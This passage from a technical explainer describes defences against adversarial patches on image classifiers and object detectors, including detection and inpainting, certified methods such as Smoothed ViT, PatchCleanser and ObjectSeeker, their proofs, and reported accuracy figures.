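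To find the patch, the method compresses the image again as a JPEG and measures how much each pixel changes. Highly detailed areas, including many patches, change the most because JPEG compression discards fine detail. The method also measures how much information each small window shares with its neighbours, then averages the two measurements into one map of suspicious areas.

The map has blurred edges, so the method also uses FastSAM, a general segmentation model, to outline every object and region in the image. It treats a region as a patch if the region and a suspicious area overlap by at least 0.9. This test is strict enough that the method leaves a 64×64-pixel patch in place if the suspicious area covers only 60×60 pixels of it, an overlap of 0.88.

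A second network then fills in the region. It uses Fourier transforms to draw on the whole image at once, so it can repair larger gaps than a method that copies only nearby pixels. The filled-in content is still a guess, and a detector may miss an object if the patch covered its most distinctive part.

Gu and Jafarnejadsani tested noise-like, printable and adaptive patches, and reported that their method outperformed the other defences they evaluated. This comparison doesn't establish how much accuracy a detector keeps under an adaptive attack. The method also depends on patches having more fine detail than their surroundings, and patches designed to look natural are less likely to have it.

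## Which defences come with a proof?

Smoothed ViT and PatchCleanser can prove, for many images, that no patch up to a set size will make a classifier give the wrong answer. DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker provide a narrower guarantee for object detectors, which covers attacks that hide objects but not attacks that make the detector report objects that aren't there.

### What a certificate states

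A certificate applies to one image. For a classifier, it guarantees that the defended model's answer stays correct whatever pixels the attacker puts in the patch and wherever the patch sits, as long as the patch doesn't exceed the stated size. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the model's weights and the defence. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that have such a guarantee. If it is 60%, the model classifies at least 60% of the test images correctly under any permitted attack.

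The guarantee covers printed patches only if they change nothing outside the permitted region. A shadow on the rest of the scene would break this condition. The guarantee also doesn't cover larger or additional patches unless the proof allows for them. An image that the model misclassifies without a patch can't count as certified.

Researchers compute certified accuracy on clean images with known labels. A deployed camera supplies unlabelled images, some of which may already contain a patch. As *PatchCleanser* points out, certified accuracy therefore estimates how robust the system will be but doesn't guarantee anything about an individual image. *MRCert* (2026) aims to certify images that may already contain a patch.

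### Voting over narrow strips

In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) built Smoothed ViT on an earlier defence called derandomised smoothing. The model classifies the image one vertical strip at a time, and the class with the most votes wins. An image 224 pixels wide has 224 strips, one starting at each column, because strips that reach the right edge continue from the left.

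If the patch is m pixels wide and each strip is b pixels wide, the patch can touch at most

k = m + b − 1

strips. In the worst case, every touched strip switches its vote from the top class to the runner-up. Each switch shrinks the lead by two votes, so the top class is safe if it leads by more than 2k.

For example, a 32×32 patch covers 2% of the image and can touch at most 50 strips that are 19 pixels wide. The top class therefore needs a lead of more than 100 votes. If "dog" has 150 votes, "cat" has 40 and the other classes share 34, the patch can at worst change the top two counts to 100 and 90, so "dog" still wins. If "dog" has 140 votes and "cat" has 50, the patch might change them to 90 and 100.

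Transformers suit this method because they can drop the tokens of tiles that are completely hidden. The model adds position vectors before dropping any tokens, so the remaining ones still carry their locations. A 19-pixel strip usually overlaps two of the 14 columns of tiles, which leaves 28 of the 196 image tokens. These 28 can exchange information in the first attention layer. A convolutional network has to process the hidden pixels too, and it combines distant parts of the strip only after several layers.

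Salman and colleagues trained each model on images reduced to random strips. The table shows their ImageNet results, with certified accuracy for square patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the image.

| Model and strip width | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% | Certified, 2% | Certified, 3% | Seconds per 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, 19 pixels | 51.5% | 22.8% | 18.3% | 15.3% | 149.5 |
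| ViT-S, 19 pixels | 63.5% | 36.8% | 31.6% | 27.9% | 14.0 |
| ViT-B, 19 pixels | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% | 31.5 |
| ViT-B, 37 pixels | 73.2% | 43.0% | 38.2% | 34.1% | 58.7 |
| ViT-B, 19 pixels, every tenth strip | 68.3% | 36.9% | 36.9% | 31.4% | 3.2 |

ViT-S had a certified accuracy about 13 points higher than ResNet50, a network of similar size, and ran about ten times faster. Without a defence, transformers were mostly easier to fool with a tile-sized patch. They do better with this defence because the vote depends on how well the model classifies a small part of an image.

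The guarantee lowers accuracy and slows inference. An ordinary ViT-B reached 81.8% clean accuracy and took 0.95 seconds, while the version with 19-pixel strips scored 12.5 points lower and took 33 times as long. Using only every tenth strip recovers most of the speed but makes the count coarser. Away from the image's edges, patches covering 1% and 2% of the image can both touch up to five of these strips, which would explain why their certified accuracies are equal.

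A 16×16 patch covers 0.5% of the image, so the certificates for 1% patches apply to it. Attention-Fool's patches of this size left an undefended ViT-B with 0.1% accuracy. The smoothed ViT-B would keep at least 43.8% accuracy on its own test set against any patch of this size, including one optimised to draw attention.

### Masking twice

PatchCleanser works with any classifier and hides a small part of the image at a time instead of most of it. It uses a fixed set of overlapping square masks, normally in a six-by-six grid. Every patch up to the chosen size must fit completely inside at least one mask, so if the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, s is 33 and the masks are 64 pixels wide, so each hides about 8% of the image.

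The defence then works as follows:

1. It classifies 36 copies of the image, each with a different mask. If all the answers agree, it outputs that answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each copy whose answer differs from the most common one and adds each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask. If the answer never changes, it outputs that answer.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, it outputs the most common answer from the first round.

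To certify an image, the researcher checks the clean version with every pair of masks, including pairs in which both masks are the same. There are 666 distinct combinations. If the classifier is correct on all of them, no permitted patch can make the defence return a wrong answer:

- A wrong answer can't be unanimous in the first round. One mask hides the whole patch, and the classifier is correct on that copy.
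- A wrong minority answer can't pass the second round. One of the second masks hides the patch and brings back the correct answer, which breaks the agreement.
- A wrong answer can't win by default. The correct answer would then be in the minority, and the copy with the patch hidden would have passed the second round.

On ImageNet, *PatchCleanser* reports clean accuracy of about 84% with a ViT-B, within one point of the undefended model. Certified accuracy was 66.4%, 62.1% and 59.0% for patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the image. Each image took about 672 milliseconds when processed alone. A version with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds, but its certified accuracy for 2% patches fell to 44.3%. Salman and colleagues timed large batches, so their times aren't directly comparable. A patch can also slow the defence by making its predictions disagree, which raises the number of classifications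 from 36 to as many as 1,296.

The guarantee weakens when the attacker can use a larger patch, more patches or more shapes. Certified accuracy fell to 46.1% for a 64×64 patch and 20.5% for a 112×112 one. In a test on 500 images, certified accuracy was 63.2% for one patch covering 2% of the image, but 45.8% for two patches covering 1% each. Allowing any rectangle with 1% of the pixels, instead of only a square, lowered certified accuracy from 68.2% to 49.8%.

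PatchCleanser needs an estimate of the patch size to build its masks, and its guarantee doesn't hold if the real patch is larger. Smoothed ViT uses the patch size only to compute the certificate, so the same vote can be certified against a small patch but not a large one.

### Why the proofs don't depend on attention

Both methods control which pixels each prediction can use. If a strip misses the patch or a mask covers it, the model receives none of the patch's pixels, so no query in that run can attend to them. For predictions made with any of the patch visible, the proofs assume that the attacker can choose any answer, so they hold however much attention the patch receives.

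A cap on attention weights gives no such guarantee, because even a small weight can carry a harmful value, and its effects can pass through many layers. Similarly, the only change to YOLOv2 that completely stopped Saha and colleagues' remote patch was blocking information from distant parts of the image.

The proofs require the model to classify partly masked images correctly. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that, for a patch covering 2.4% of the image, the original PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of traffic-sign images with a wide convolutional network and 4.8% with ResNet50. Training the networks on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, but lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 points. Without that training, the defence slightly reduced accuracy under a real patch, because the networks misclassified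 the masked signs. The test used 2,000 images, and each network was trained only once.

### The highest certified results for classifiers

The next table compares results for a ViT on ImageNet at matched patch sizes. Clean accuracy is for the 2% setting.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% | Certified, 2% | Certified, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed ViT, 19-pixel strips | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% |
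| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| MSGreedyCutout | 82.4% | not given | 64.9% | not given |
| CertMask (claimed) | 84.5% | 77.6% | 75.5% | 74.0% |

MSGreedyCutout appears to be the method from *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), which keeps PatchCleanser's procedure but changes how the classifier learns to handle masks. The figures for MSGreedyCutout come from the CertMask paper.

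The highest reported numbers have the weakest proof behind them. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses one round of masks, placed so that exactly six of them cover any permitted patch. If the predictions on the masked images disagree and one class appears exactly six times, the defence outputs that class. Otherwise it outputs the most common class. The paper's theorems prove that the masks cover the patch, but not that this rule always picks the correct class.

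A counterexample can easily be built for the 2% setting, which by the paper's formula uses at least 1,176 masked copies. Suppose the six copies that hide the patch are classified as "dog", one other copy is too, and the patch causes the rest, at least 1,169, to be classified as "cat". No class appears exactly six times, so the defence outputs "cat". A mask that hides most of the patch could easily produce the extra "dog" answer. Lyu and colleagues' figures therefore can't be treated as proven. Among the figures in the table that have a complete proof, the highest come from PatchCleanser's procedure.

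*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) guarantees that the correct class stays among the model's top k answers, and certifies between 29.9% and 57.3% of samples when the patch is 96 pixels wide. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser to images with several labels. *PatchCURE* (2023) is designed to reduce computation by applying the masks to a network's internal features, each of which depends on only a small part of the image.

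Certifying that a defence will raise an alarm is also easier than certifying that it will give the correct answer. *PatchCleanser* tested an older alarm-based method, Minority Reports, on patches covering 2% of the image and found a highest certified accuracy of 74.3%. But an attacker can stop such a system from classifying anything by constantly triggering its alarm. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) tested alarm-based defences against real patches and reported that its own method succeeded more than 80% of the time.

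### Why detectors are harder to certify

A detector's outputs are harder to combine than a classifier's, because each run returns a different list of boxes instead of a single label. A mask can cut an object in half, so the detector may find only part of it or report it several times. The defence must merge these boxes without discarding a true box in favour of a false one. The patch may also cover the object, leaving little to detect.

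*DetectorGuard* (2021) introduced the first provable defence against patches that hide objects. It uses a robust image classifier to look for signs of objects. If the detector's boxes don't account for them, it raises an alarm instead of returning detections. The guarantee doesn't cover the object's class.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) returns a set of detections instead of an alarm. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and, for each line, masks one side and then the other. It runs an ordinary detector on these 120 masked images and on the original. If a line doesn't cross the patch, one of its two masks hides the whole patch. The method doesn't require knowing the patch's size or shape.

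ObjectSeeker keeps every box from the original image. It discards a box from a masked image if more than 60% of its area lies inside an original box of the same class, then merges the remaining boxes that overlap strongly. An attacker could exploit the discarding step by creating a false box that replaces a true one, so the proof calculates how much of the object the replacement must still cover:

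guaranteed coverage = (0.6 × area of masked box − its area outside the object) / area of object

Suppose the object fills 10,000 pixels, and a box from a masked image covers 5,000 of those pixels and 500 outside the object. The guaranteed coverage is (3,300 − 500)/10,000, or 28%. To certify an object, the method must find a suitable box for every permitted patch location.

The main tests required only that the final box cover some part of the object, however small. Certified recall is the share of all real objects with this guarantee. The table gives results for a square patch covering 1% of the image, at thresholds where the unattacked detector finds 80% of the objects in Pascal VOC and 60% in COCO. "Far" means the patch is more than 10% of the image's width and height away from the object.

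| Detector and dataset | Defence | Patch far away | Patch nearby | Patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN with Swin, VOC | DetectorGuard | 31.2% | 23.0% | 10.4% |
| | ObjectSeeker, any class | 70.8% | 58.0% | 26.9% |
| | ObjectSeeker, correct class | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| YOLOR, COCO | DetectorGuard | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| | ObjectSeeker, any class | 44.6% | 31.8% | 18.1% |
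| | ObjectSeeker, correct class | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |

In these comparisons, ObjectSeeker certified at least twice as many objects as DetectorGuard, except with YOLOR on VOC, where it certified between 1.5 and 2 times as many. It lowered average precision on clean images by only about one point. The protection was strongest against patches far from the object, such as a patch in a corner that draws the model's attention. The last column applies if the attacker can place the patch anywhere.

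ObjectSeeker needs much more computation than DetectorGuard, which only doubles the running time. Xiang and colleagues estimate that ObjectSeeker could process a VOC image in 40 milliseconds with eight GPUs and other optimisations. DetectorGuard certified more objects when ObjectSeeker was limited to less than about 20 times the original detector's running time. These detector results date from 2021 and 2022, so they may not be the best available today.

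Neither defence guarantees that a reported object is real. ObjectSeeker passes on every box from the unmasked image, so a patch can still make it report a false stop sign. Even the guarantee against hiding allows some false boxes. If a patch produced one "person" box as large as the whole image, that box would cover every pedestrian and could replace all their individual boxes. Each pedestrian would count as detected, although the output would no longer show where any of them were.
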